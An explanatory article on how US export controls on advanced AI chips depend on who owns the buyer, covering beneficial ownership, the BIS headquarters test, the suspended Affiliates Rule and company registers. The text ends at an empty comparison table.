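# Who owns the buyers of AI chips: beneficial ownership, ownership changes after approval, and export enforcement

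## What is beneficial ownership, and why does it matter for AI chips?

A company's beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if its register lists someone else. The term comes mostly from money-laundering law, which deals with companies whose records often omit the person who profits from them. Beneficial ownership matters for AI chips because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to Chinese companies, wherever those companies operate. A seller that ships servers to a data center in Malaysia therefore has to find out who ultimately owns or controls the buyer, and the buyer's name and address aren't enough to establish that.

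The usual definition of a beneficial owner comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under FATF's March 2023 *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons*, a beneficial owner is a natural person who has a controlling ownership interest in a company or exercises ultimate effective control over it in some other way. A company can have several beneficial owners.

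### Who is who in a chain of companies

Take an invented buyer with three layers above it:

- DataCo, a Malaysian company, buys AI chips and runs them in a data center.
- HoldCo, a Singapore holding company, has all of DataCo's shares.
- The Fund, an investment company in an offshore financial center, put up HoldCo's money and collects its profits.
- Lin, an investor in Shanghai, owns the Fund.

The *legal owner* of DataCo is HoldCo, which holds title to its shares. Anyone who looks up DataCo finds only this Singapore parent. Looking up HoldCo should lead to the Fund, but suppose it leads to Tan, a Singapore lawyer who has privately agreed to hold HoldCo's shares for the Fund and vote as it directs. Tan is a *nominee*. (A director who serves on someone else's behalf is also called a nominee.) The register entries are genuine, but a searcher who stops there will conclude that a Singapore lawyer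 owns a Malaysian data center.

The Fund is the *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of the group, and Lin is the *beneficial owner*. A seller who looks beyond Tan and correctly identifies the Fund learns that the top company is offshore, but still doesn't know Lin's name or that Lin lives in Shanghai.

*Control* is the power to direct a company through votes, board seats, contracts or debt, with or without a majority of the shares. Lin has control here by owning everything, but ownership and control can belong to different people. FATF lists shares with extra votes, the right to appoint most of the senior management, and loans that convert into voting shares as means of control. It also lists informal ties, such as those between relatives, but concedes that these are hard to detect. An ordinary bank loan rarely gives the lender control. If Lin sold the Fund to a cousin in Dubai but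 kept a loan to DataCo that could convert into a majority of its votes, Lin would still have much of the power over DataCo after selling the shares.

Ownership percentages can mislead even when there is no nominee. Suppose Lin owns 51% of the Fund, the Fund owns 51% of HoldCo, and HoldCo owns 51% of DataCo. Lin's stake in DataCo is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%, yet Lin can outvote everyone else at every level. FATF lets countries set an ownership threshold as high as 25%. A country that applied a 25% threshold to the multiplied stake and checked nothing else would miss Lin. That is why FATF counts people with ultimate control as beneficial owners, however few shares they have.

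Chains like this one are common in cross-border investment, and most exist for ordinary tax and financial reasons, but they still make ownership hard for officials to trace. Malaysian authorities can see HoldCo, Singaporean authorities can see Tan, and only authorities in the Fund's home jurisdiction can identify Lin directly, if they ask. FATF observes that criminal networks deliberately split their companies, assets, agents and bank accounts between countries so that no single authority can see the whole network.

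### Why the country of delivery is not enough

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the chip controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Where the EAR require a license, the exporter needs BIS's permission for the stated export, parties and use.

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later. BIS (2023) justified the tighter rule by arguing that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and speed up military planning and logistics. It also cited high-tech surveillance and China's use of advanced computers for signals intelligence. Another aim, which Congress wrote into the 2018 export control statute, was to keep the US lead in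 technology.

The rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (in trillions per second) times the bit length of the operation. The most tightly controlled class included data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some less powerful but densely built ones. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832.

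The buyer's identity matters so much partly because, as BIS says in its rule, it believes China's policy of military-civil fusion has made it much harder to identify transactions that will serve only civilian ends. If regulators can't rely much on a Chinese company's assurance about how it will use the chips, they have to base the control on who the company is.

The simplest way to do that is by name. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which covered exports need a license, and it usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. But according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, November 2025 version), a listing does not by itself reach a legally separate subsidiary, although a subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent is probably breaking the law. A broader rule would cover foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, but BIS has suspended it through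 January 10, 2027, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) reports.

Controls by country fail in a similar way. The 2022 rule covered exports to China and Macau, but a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary somewhere else. By October 2023 BIS was citing credible reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and were operating data centers abroad. It extended the controls to more countries, and they came to cover about 40, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also added what amounts to a headquarters test. From November 2023, advanced chips needed a license anywhere in the world if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under US arms embargo, which includes China.

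Malaysia and Singapore were not among the 40, so for three years, whether a shipment to a company like DataCo needed a license depended almost entirely on who owned the company. A worldwide license requirement was added to the rules in January 2025, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the requirement. Some exporters apparently doubted that the headquarters test still applied after these changes, but BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that it did.

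Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have needed a license regardless of ownership, with an exception for certain US-related parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement with a narrower exception. Ownership still matters, but much of the work of assessing it has moved from the seller, who used to decide whether a license was necessary, to the BIS officials who decide whether to grant one.

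### Smuggling, owning and renting

A restricted party is a person or company that may not receive the chips without a license because it is on a list, because of where it is headquartered, or because of who its parent is. There are three main ways such a party can benefit from chips that BIS allowed someone else to receive, and knowing who owns the buyer helps more against some of them than others.

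**Smuggling.** The chips leave DataCo's building, or never reach it, and end up in China. Export lawyers call this diversion, which means that a controlled item goes to an unauthorized user, place or use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion in the five countries added in November 2026. A smuggler doesn't need to own the buyer, since a dishonest reseller can divert the chips even if its shareholders have done nothing wrong. Showing that chips were smuggled therefore takes physical evidence, such as serial numbers, shipping records and servers missing from their racks, and an unusual ownership structure is at most a reason to investigate further.

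**Owning.** The chips stay at the location listed in the paperwork, and every customs form can be accurate. An inspector who visits DataCo would find every server there, but Lin collects the profits and decides who uses the machines. Ownership disclosure is most directly relevant to this route because the only problem is who ultimately owns the company.

**Renting.** A Shanghai AI company with no stake in DataCo pays to use DataCo's chips over the internet. This is usually called remote access, and its legal position was unclear for years. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had once advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centers in Southeast Asia grew on that understanding. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes Malaysia,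 Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand becoming top-ten importers of AI chips while demand in China fell sharply.

The November 2026 rule closes part of that route. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. National Law Review puts that at 758 H100s. Applying this limit requires knowing who owns DataCo's customers, which a list of DataCo's own shareholders doesn't show. BIS therefore expects the exporter to obtain details of the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Otherwise a Chinese company could spin off a foreign affiliate and rent computing power through it.

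The routes also overlap. If Lin owns DataCo, Lin can lease its capacity to a company in Shanghai at any price they agree on. BIS cited a similar risk in 2023 when it justified the headquarters test, saying that Chinese companies would set up cloud servers in other countries and train their models there. Real cases can be hard to assign to a single route. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner, is alleged to have diverted chips to China, but a case like this also raises questions about who owns the company and who uses its machines.

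### When anyone can ask

A company's owners can change, so a description of them is accurate only as of a particular date. Suppose two Malaysian engineers own HoldCo in January, when a seller applies for a license to ship chips to DataCo. The application describes them truthfully. BIS approves it in April, and the seller ships the chips in June and October. In December the engineers sell HoldCo to the Fund, and Tan's name goes into the register. DataCo keeps its name, address, staff and chips, which keep running for years.

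Someone could have asked about the owners at several points, with less leverage each time. During the application, BIS can require an answer and refuse the license without one. At approval, it can attach conditions about future ownership. Before each shipment, the seller can ask again and withhold the goods. Once the October delivery is installed, the seller has been paid, and BIS is dealing with a foreign company that may need nothing more from it.

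The central problem is that most checks nonetheless happen at the start, while the chips stay useful long after the ownership information is out of date. Nvidia brought out the H100 in 2022, and four years later lawyers were still using it to explain how much rented computing power is too much. Even the headquarters test, as BIS wrote it in 2023, depended on what the exporter knew "at the time of the export, reexport, or transfer". An exporter who relies in October on a form from January may miss any change in ownership since then. Checking a company register again before shipping may not fix this. FATF warns that many registries only store what companies file, and that in many countries the information is not reliably up to date.

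BIS has begun to regulate what happens to chips in the years after delivery. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center that starts providing the restricted amount of computing power after delivery must get authorization, even for chips already installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. A change in who receives the computing power triggers that duty, so if Lin takes over DataCo in December and keeps serving the same Malaysian customers, the sale may not trigger it. The May 2026 guidance was more lenient still toward installed chips. In it, BIS said that "until further notice" the guidance did not require bona fide data center operators who otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using the chips they had.

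## Which ownership tests does US chip law apply?

US chip law contains two tests of who owns a buyer. The headquarters test, which BIS is enforcing as of December 5, 2026, depends on where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended through January 10, 2027, depends on how much of the buyer belongs to parties on US restriction lists. Neither test depends directly on who the beneficial owner is, and someone who controls a data center without owning shares in it may avoid both.

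### The headquarters test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a headquarters test that took effect on November 17, 2023. A seller of advanced chips, or of computers containing them, has to find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and needs a license if either is in Macau or a D:5 country. This applies even if the buyer isn't on any list, so a seller needs a license to ship H100s to the Dubai subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese retailer.

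The later doubt about whether the test still applied arose because BIS had moved it. In 2023 the requirement sat in a section of the EAR about end users. In January 2025 BIS moved it, for the most powerful chips, into the new worldwide license requirement, part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. This made sense then, since a requirement that applies to every buyer also applies to Chinese-owned ones. But after BIS declined in May 2025 to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older test was still in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty from then on about which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied.

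In its guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS reasoned that the headquarters requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce the rule covered only chips for buyers that the headquarters test doesn't reach. BIS had never deleted the requirement, so its argument is sound on that point, and the only open question was how much of the requirement it had promised to ignore. But a seller who misjudged the scope of that promise between May 2025 and May 2026 may have shipped chips without a required license. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the Diffusion Rule, effective November 19, 2026, and described the headquarters test as existing law.

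The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review points out that BIS did not expressly say whether chips in someone else's data center count as "for" a Chinese company that rents their computing power. BIS now maintains that the rule always covered such chips, a position that many data center operators in Southeast Asia are likely to contest.

### What counts as a headquarters, or a parent?

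BIS's May 2026 guidance was meant to clarify the headquarters test, but it doesn't define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent", or cite a definition from elsewhere in the EAR. If the EAR define neither term, a seller has to choose between several plausible readings, and a sale may be legal under one but not another.

The ultimate parent of DataCo, the invented Malaysian buyer, is Lin's offshore Fund. If the Fund's headquarters is the offshore address on its registration papers, DataCo passes. If its headquarters is where the people who run it make their decisions, it is probably Lin's office in Shanghai, in which case a seller needs a license for every advanced chip it ships to DataCo. Lin's own residence matters only as evidence of where the Fund is run, because a person has no headquarters and is not a parent company.

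"Ultimate parent" is just as ambiguous, because BIS's wording contains no percentage that would settle what counts as a parent. Suppose a Chinese company owns 40% of a Singapore group and appoints most of its directors, while a dozen small investors own the rest. Accounting standards generally define a parent by control, so an accountant could well call the Chinese company the parent. A lawyer who thinks a parent must hold a majority of the shares would say the Singapore group has no parent and is itself at the top.

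When the rules can be read either way, a cautious seller can apply for a license and let BIS decide, while a less cautious one can adopt the reading that permits the sale and keep a memo explaining why. It is especially tempting to treat a buyer as Singaporean when it has moved its registered office from China to Singapore but left its founders and engineers in China.

Since November 19, 2026, these words have also determined who is exempt from the new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. A Malaysian data center's top company could, for example, be registered in Delaware but run from Shanghai. The data center qualifies for the exemption if registration determines the headquarters, but if management does, chips for it need a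 license anywhere in the world.

### The Affiliates Rule and its Treasury model

The Affiliates Rule is meant to close the gap that the Entity List leaves for legally separate subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that it had been adding such companies by name in one rule after another, while their listed owners could create more.

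BIS copied its ownership test from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US financial sanctions and keeps a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. Under OFAC's 50% rule, a company's property must generally be frozen too if listed people or companies together own half or more of it, even if OFAC hasn't listed the company itself. When BIS's rule is in force, exports to a company owned this way need the same licenses as exports to its listed owner, but the rule doesn't require anyone to freeze property.

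The rule applies to owners on the Entity List, on a separate BIS list of military end users, and on parts of the Treasury list. It makes a foreign company subject to its owners' restrictions if listed owners hold at least 50% of it "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". Companies that the rule already covers also count as listed owners, which is mainly how the rule reaches companies further down a long ownership chain.

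### How the arithmetic works

The calculation runs from the top of the ownership chain to the bottom. A company is covered if listed parties and companies the rule already covers together hold 50% or more of its shares. All of a covered company's own shareholdings then count in full at the next level down, while on this reading those of a company that isn't covered don't count at all.

- Two listed parties own 30% and 20% of a data center company. The stakes add up to 50%, so the rule covers the company, as National Law Review explains in a similar example. Neither party would have reached the threshold alone, and BIS doesn't require any evidence that they are working together.
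- A listed party owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. A is covered, so its half of B counts in full and B is covered as well. The listed party's economic share of B is only 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.
- A listed party owns 49% of A and controls its board. A is not covered. B isn't covered either, even if A owns every share in it.

The second and third cases produce an odd result. The rule covers B when the listed party is entitled to a quarter of B's profits, but may not cover B when the listed party is entitled to 49% of them and appoints the people in charge. With more layers, the listed party's share can be much smaller. If it owned half of the first company in a chain of ten, and each company owned half of the next, it would be entitled to about 0.1% of the last company's profits, and the rule would still cover that company.

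Ownership is counted level by level because someone who owns half of a company can usually block its decisions and often direct them, and so can influence how it uses the shares it holds in other companies. A multiplied stake, like Lin's 13% in the earlier example, is a poor guide to who could redirect a shipment of chips. The level-by-level method is also easier to apply, because a seller who has established that A is covered can ignore A's owners when checking A's subsidiaries.

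Some structures remain hard to classify. Suppose a listed party owns 49% of A, A owns 80% of B, and the listed party owns the other 20% of B directly. If the rule is applied one level at a time, A is not covered, so only the direct 20% counts and B is not covered either. But the listed party's combined economic share of B is 0.49 × 0.80 + 0.20, or about 59%, which could count because BIS wrote "directly or indirectly". None of the rule's worked examples resembles this case. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chip industry's trade group, complained in its comments to BIS that the rule lacked examples for complex groups with several tiers.

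When owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35% of an affiliate and another owns 15%. Selling the first company anything under the EAR requires a license, which BIS presumes it will refuse. Selling to the second requires a license only for goods on BIS's control list, and BIS decides case by case. Sales to the affiliate follow the first company's terms. The same terms would apply if the stakes were reversed, so a 15% shareholder can determine the terms for the whole affiliate.

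The rule does not apply to US companies, even those wholly owned by a listed party, though they must still follow the ordinary export rules when they ship abroad. BIS also lists certain addresses, often those of corporate service firms through which many suspicious shipments have passed. If a parent company uses a listed address but is not itself named on the list, its use of the address does not bring its subsidiaries under the rule. An affiliate can also ask for an exemption from an interagency committee, which adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to modify an entry.

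### What a seller has to find out

The seller bears most of the risk under the Affiliates Rule. BIS can penalize a seller for shipping to a covered company without a license even if the seller didn't know that listed parties owned it (strict liability), though what the seller knew affects the size of the penalty. A clean result from the government's screening list doesn't establish that a buyer is outside the rule, because the list contains only parties that agencies have named, and many covered affiliates would not be on it.

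Under Red Flag 29, a seller that knows a foreign party to the sale has a listed owner must find out how large the owner's stake is. If it can't, it must get whatever license the listed owner would need, unless an exception applies. The application must name the listed owner, describe the seller's research and explain why the seller could not determine the percentage. If BIS finds that the stake is below 50%, it returns the application and tells the seller that no license is needed.

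Red Flag 29 rightly puts the burden of uncertainty on the buyer, at least in principle, because vague ownership records delay the buyer's purchase and may prevent it. Without the rule, a buyer with a listed shareholder would do best to keep its records vague, since a seller who couldn't establish 50% ownership might feel free to ship. But the seller's duty begins only once it knows of a listed owner. A seller that has found none, perhaps because a nominee holds the shares, has only the general advice to do due diligence and still faces strict liability.

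Stakes below 50% don't trigger a license requirement under the rule. But BIS treats a "significant minority" stake as a warning sign, along with overlapping boards and other signs of control, and expects the seller to look more closely. BIS also warned that such a company might itself be added to the Entity List. In the 49% example above, the seller has to satisfy itself that the chips are not really going to the listed shareholder. It may then ship them if no other rule prohibits it.

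### Owning and controlling are different legal questions

Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) reports that BIS says the Affiliates Rule addresses ownership, not control. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* identifies the source as number 43 in the agency's published answers on the Entity List, and adds that the rule doesn't cover a company if listed parties control it but own less than half of it.

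The distinction matters most when investors control a company through contracts instead of shares. In a *variable interest entity*, an investor signs agreements that give it a company's profits and the power to make the company's decisions, while other people remain the registered shareholders. Chinese internet companies have long used this arrangement to raise money abroad in industries where China restricts foreign ownership. It would also work in the opposite direction. A listed company could sign such agreements with the Malaysian shareholders of a data center and still own none of it for the purposes of the Affiliates Rule. BIS did not specify in its guidance whether a parent is an owner or a controller, so it is unclear whether the listed company would count as the "ultimate parent" under the headquarters test.

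Investment funds raise a related problem, because fund managers usually contribute little of a fund's money. If a listed firm manages a fund and owns 1% of it, and unlisted investors own the other 99%, the fund is not covered, even though the manager decides what it buys and how it votes its shares. A Singapore fund with twenty Chinese investors, each holding 5%, would probably pass both tests, because it has no obvious parent, its headquarters is in Singapore, and none of its investors is on a list.

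According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's account of BIS's published answers, a general ban in the EAR still applies if a seller knows that a company is acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed party to get around the rules. The ban can cover any structure, even one with no shared ownership. But it applies only if the seller knows what the company is doing, and good contracts are designed to reveal very little of that to outsiders.

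| | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller must establish | Whether the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country | Whether listed parties, or companies already covered, own 50% or more of the buyer |
| Goods affected | Advanced chips and computers containing them | Any goods under the EAR that would need a license for the listed owner |
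| Control by contract | Unclear, because BIS's guidance does not define a parent | Not covered, though it may be a warning sign |
| Individual owners | Not covered as such, even if they live in China | Covered only if the individual is on a list |
| Funds | May miss a fund based elsewhere with many Chinese investors | Misses a fund that a listed manager runs but mostly doesn't own |
| In force on December 5, 2026? | Yes, since November 17, 2023 | No, suspended through January 10, 2027 |

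For AI chips, the headquarters test already covers many of the buyers that the Affiliates Rule would cover. If a listed Beijing company owns all of a Malaysian subsidiary, advanced chips for that subsidiary need a license today. The Affiliates Rule would add affiliates of listed companies headquartered outside the D:5 group, such as the Japanese subsidiary of a listed trading firm in Singapore. It would also cover a buyer that several listed Chinese companies own together when none of them holds enough to be its parent. The rule would not cover Chinese companies that aren't on any list, and the headquarters test would remain the main control on those.

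### A rule caught up in a trade truce

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks, from September 29 through November 9, 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). On October 30, the United States and China reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

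A BIS notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended all of the rule's changes for a year and set them to return automatically on November 10, 2026. In late September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last two more months, and on November 9 BIS extended the suspension to match. If BIS does nothing more, the rule will return when the suspension ends on January 10, 2027. National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool and warns that Washington could extend the suspension again or end it abruptly.

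Lawyers disagree about whether sellers have to follow Red Flag 29 while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says the duty continues. That appears to be a mistake, because BIS had put Red Flag 29 in part 732 of its regulations, and the 2025 notice suspended all of the rule's changes, including those to part 732. Crowell & Moring itself lists part 732 among the parts that the latest extension affects. BIS's older guidance on red flags still applies, so a seller who learns that a listed company owns part of its customer can't ignore it. OFAC's 50% rule also remains in force, but it applies only when the owner is on the Treasury's list.

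### Is 50% the right line?

BIS chose 50% largely because exporters already knew how to use it. Companies that comply with US sanctions should already be checking for 50% ownership, and software vendors sell tools for this. A lower threshold would have required a second calculation. A fixed percentage also lets two sellers with the same information reach the same conclusion, which is much harder with a test of control. One compliance officer might think that three of seven board seats amount to control when the other directors rarely attend, and another might not.

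The rule's obvious weakness is that a listed party can keep 49% of a company without triggering it. BIS says the interagency committee can still add an affiliate below 50% to the Entity List by name if specific facts justify it, but this brings back some of the slow case-by-case work that the rule was meant to reduce. BIS also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. A 25% threshold would cover a listed party that holds 49% and has a friendly board, but no ownership threshold would cover one that controls a company through contracts and owns none of it.

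The Semiconductor Industry Association argued instead that the rule restricts too much. Its members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and stand to lose sales, so its estimates deserve some caution. It counted more than 3,000 parties on the Entity List, 400 on the military list and over 13,000 on the relevant parts of the Treasury list, and calculated that the rule would add thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of affiliates. BIS expected only about 245 extra license applications a year. Both figures could be right, because the rule can affect many companies without leading to many applications if sellers simply drop customers whose ownership looks complicated. The association fears losing sales in this way.

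Much of the association's case was that the rule would mostly affect ordinary goods with few or no other controls, which foreign competitors could easily supply instead. This objection is serious for cheap consumer components but weaker for advanced AI chips. US controls on those chips extend to many made abroad with US technology, and BIS kept the worldwide scope of that provision in November 2026. A buyer cut off from Nvidia therefore can't easily get an equivalent from another supplier that relies on US technology, although it might turn to Chinese chips.

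The association is more convincing on the comparison with the Treasury. OFAC's restrictions mainly bind Americans, whereas BIS's still apply when goods are resold abroad. A reseller in Singapore that passes an American product to a customer in Vietnam would have to check that customer's owners, even if no American took part in the sale. BIS's argument that exporters already do this work is much less persuasive for such a reseller, which may never have needed a US sanctions compliance program. The association warned that foreign firms would stop using American components to avoid these checks. American AI chips are harder to avoid, so the more likely problem there is that small resellers will do the checks badly.

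Even large companies may struggle to do these ownership checks well. The association pointed out that screening vendors use different data and can disagree about who owns a company. It also doubted that their tools could yet add up stakes held by several listed parties, as in the 30% and 20% example. In some countries ownership records are closed, and the association warned that investigating a company's possible military ties could be treated as espionage. BIS acknowledged that complying with the rule would take more time and money than checking names, particularly where a listed company is privately held. It suggested using commercial screening services and said it might publish guidance on particular affiliates. That would help, but a seller who relied on a vendor's wrong answer would still be liable.

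The association also argued that BIS had presumed affiliates to be risky without giving examples of diversion through them. It proposed that BIS mark the Entity List entries where there was evidence that the listed company passed goods through its affiliates, and apply the ownership rule only to those. This is a reasonable alternative, because a marked entry would still cover any subsidiary the company set up later, and BIS would not have to list each one separately. But the rule would not apply until BIS had caught a company using an affiliate this way or found strong signs that it might. BIS preferred to apply the rule to everyone and exempt those who can show that they pose little risk.

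The industry association asked BIS to define "significant minority ownership" using criteria from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. These criteria include board seats, proxy votes, special shares and agreements between small shareholders to act together. Adopting them would make the warning sign more useful, because they describe several ways a 49% owner can run a company. The association also asked how often sellers should recheck their customers, because a covered company can leave the rule's scope by changing its shareholders.

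BIS hasn't answered these requests. It did not consider the public comments when it suspended the rule in 2025 or when it extended the suspension in November 2026, but it promised to consider them in later rulemaking. The association had asked for a delay of at least 60 days so that companies could prepare, and the trade truce has given them 14 months.

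## What do company registers reveal about a buyer's owners?

A seller checking whether a buyer has a Chinese parent will usually start with the company register in the buyer's country. Ordinary registers list a company's address and directors, and often its shareholders, and in most places anyone can search them for free or for a small fee. Many countries now also have a beneficial ownership register, which is supposed to name the people behind the shareholders, but most let only their own authorities see it. A chip seller in California could find out that Tan holds the shares in HoldCo, the invented Singapore holding company, but probably not on whose behalf. BIS would have to ask the Singapore government for that information.

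### What countries have to collect

The international standard for these registers is FATF's Recommendation 24. According to FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022), the March 2022 version requires countries to have adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about who owns and controls companies. A country now needs at least two sources. Companies must know their own beneficial owners, and either a public body must hold the same information or the country must have another system that gives its authorities quick access to it.

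The company usually files the names itself, through a director, its secretary or the firm that set it up. It has to report anyone whose ownership reaches a threshold, commonly 25%, and anyone who controls the company by other means. If it can't find such a person, FATF standards require it to record a senior manager, but this doesn't make the manager a beneficial owner. A company can easily have no one who meets either test. If six unconnected investors in Shanghai owned equal shares of DataCo, each would have about 17%, and DataCo could truthfully file only the name of its Malaysian managing director.

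Singapore also lets a company name an executive when it believes that someone controls it but can't identify the person. A company may therefore name an executive either because nobody controls it or because it doesn't know who does. A chip seller would want to treat those two kinds of buyer very differently.

FATF wants countries to update the information within a reasonable period after a change, and suggests one month. It also distinguishes checking a person's identity from checking their status as a beneficial owner. If HoldCo names Tan as its beneficial owner, a passport is enough to establish that Tan exists. Checking Tan's status requires finding out whether Tan votes the shares independently or on the Fund's instructions. Share certificates and board minutes may help, but HoldCo won't submit an undisclosed agreement between Tan and the Fund.

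In its commentary *FATF recommendation 24*, Open Ownership, a group that campaigns for ownership transparency, welcomed the new duty to verify but complained that FATF gave little detail on what counts as adequate verification. Many countries supplement their own checks with discrepancy reports, in which a bank compares the register with what its customer has told it and reports any difference. The Tax Justice Network, another campaign group, points out that this fails when the customer has told the same lie to the bank and the register. Discrepancy reports are therefore good at catching owners who forgot to update one of the records, but not owners who are deliberately hiding.

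### Registers and chip law look for different owners

A beneficial ownership register is meant to name individuals, but the two ownership tests in US chip law are mostly about companies. For some chip sales, even a perfect register would therefore lack the information needed to apply those tests.

Suppose a large Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders owns all of DataCo. None of those shareholders holds close to 25%, so a register that contains only natural persons might list a manager and leave out the Chinese company. The ordinary shareholder list would identify the parent. FATF suggests that countries might also record the companies between the beneficial owner and the registered company, but treats this as useful extra information.

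A register with a 25% threshold can also miss owners who matter under the Affiliates Rule, because that rule adds up the stakes of separate listed parties and applies its 50% threshold to the total. Four listed individuals with 15% each would own 60% of a company, enough for the rule to cover it if it were in force, but none of them would have to appear in the register on the basis of ownership alone. A seller would again do better with the full list of shareholders, as long as none of them is a nominee.

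The shareholder list is better for finding a corporate parent whose ownership is not concealed, and the beneficial ownership register is better for finding Lin. But the seller, who has the legal duty to find out who owns the buyer before shipping, has no access to the beneficial ownership register.

### What Singapore's registers would show about HoldCo

Singapore's company registrar, the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), has kept a central register of "registrable controllers", its term for beneficial owners, since 2020. A new company has to file on the day it registers, according to ACRA's *Filing with the Central Register of Registrable Controllers (RORC)*. For later changes, *Setting up & maintaining a Register of Registrable Controllers (RORC)* gives the company seven days to update its own copy and two business days after that to file with ACRA.

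These deadlines are short, but the seven days begin only when the controller tells the company about the change, so a controller who says nothing can delay the start indefinitely. Companies must also send their controllers a notice every year asking them to confirm their details, so an honest oversight should be discovered within about a year.

A company that files late risks a fine of up to S$25,000, up from S$5,000 before the rules changed in 2025, according to the law firm WLP. That is a serious sum for a small trading company but a minor one for a buyer of AI chips. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an order for 750 servers at $170 million in one alleged smuggling scheme, which is about $227,000 per server, or more than ten times the maximum fine.

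An outsider who buys HoldCo's business profile will see Tan as the shareholder. Kyckr, which sells company data, says the profile also shows which shareholders are nominees. That warning is useful, but it appears only if Tan and the Fund declared their arrangement. Even then, the profile doesn't identify whom Tan represents, because Singapore reserves that information for law enforcement. Kyckr adds that a searcher in practice needs a SingPass, Singapore's digital identity, to see shareholders. A seller abroad would have to use a local agent or a data vendor.

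Singapore's police can see much more, but they may not be able to identify Lin. FATF's *MER Singapore 2026* (2026), an evaluation of the country's defenses against money laundering, found that a company doesn't have to identify the ultimate beneficial owner of another company that controls it. HoldCo could therefore list only the Fund in the central register. Singapore's authorities can trace a chain of Singapore companies through their own records, but they need foreign help to trace the owners of an offshore fund. At the end of 2024, 4,165 companies, about 1% of the register, had listed only foreign corporations as their owners.

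FATF rightly counts this as a serious weakness in fighting money laundering. It helps with the headquarters test, though, because a foreign corporation named in that field may well be the parent that BIS wants to know about. But no filing deadline can keep the entry from going out of date. If Lin sells the Fund, the Fund still controls HoldCo, so HoldCo has nothing to update.

Some entities are missing from the central register. Variable capital companies, a form that Singapore created for investment funds, keep their own ownership records and don't file them with ACRA. Foreign companies that don't count as carrying on business in Singapore don't register with ACRA, though they can have bank accounts there, invest money and make isolated transactions. The Fund could therefore pay for servers from a Singapore account without being registered, though the bank would still have to identify the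 Fund's owners. From 2020 to 2024, these unregistered foreign companies were the subject of 9,252 suspicious transaction reports, more than a fifth of all those about companies, partnerships and trusts. Singapore rates their money-laundering risk as high.

### How other places compare

The table compares Singapore with six other places where a chip buyer or its owners might register. The details for Malaysia come from its 2024 amendments to the Companies Act and the registrar's guidelines. Those for the UAE come from Cabinet Decision 109 of 2023, for Hong Kong from the 2018 amendments to its Companies Ordinance, for the Cayman Islands from the Beneficial Ownership Transparency Act, and for China from measures that its central bank and market regulator put into force in November 2024. Each row gives the year of the main rules, which may have changed since.

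| Place | Ownership threshold | Time to report a change | Who outside government can see beneficial owners | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
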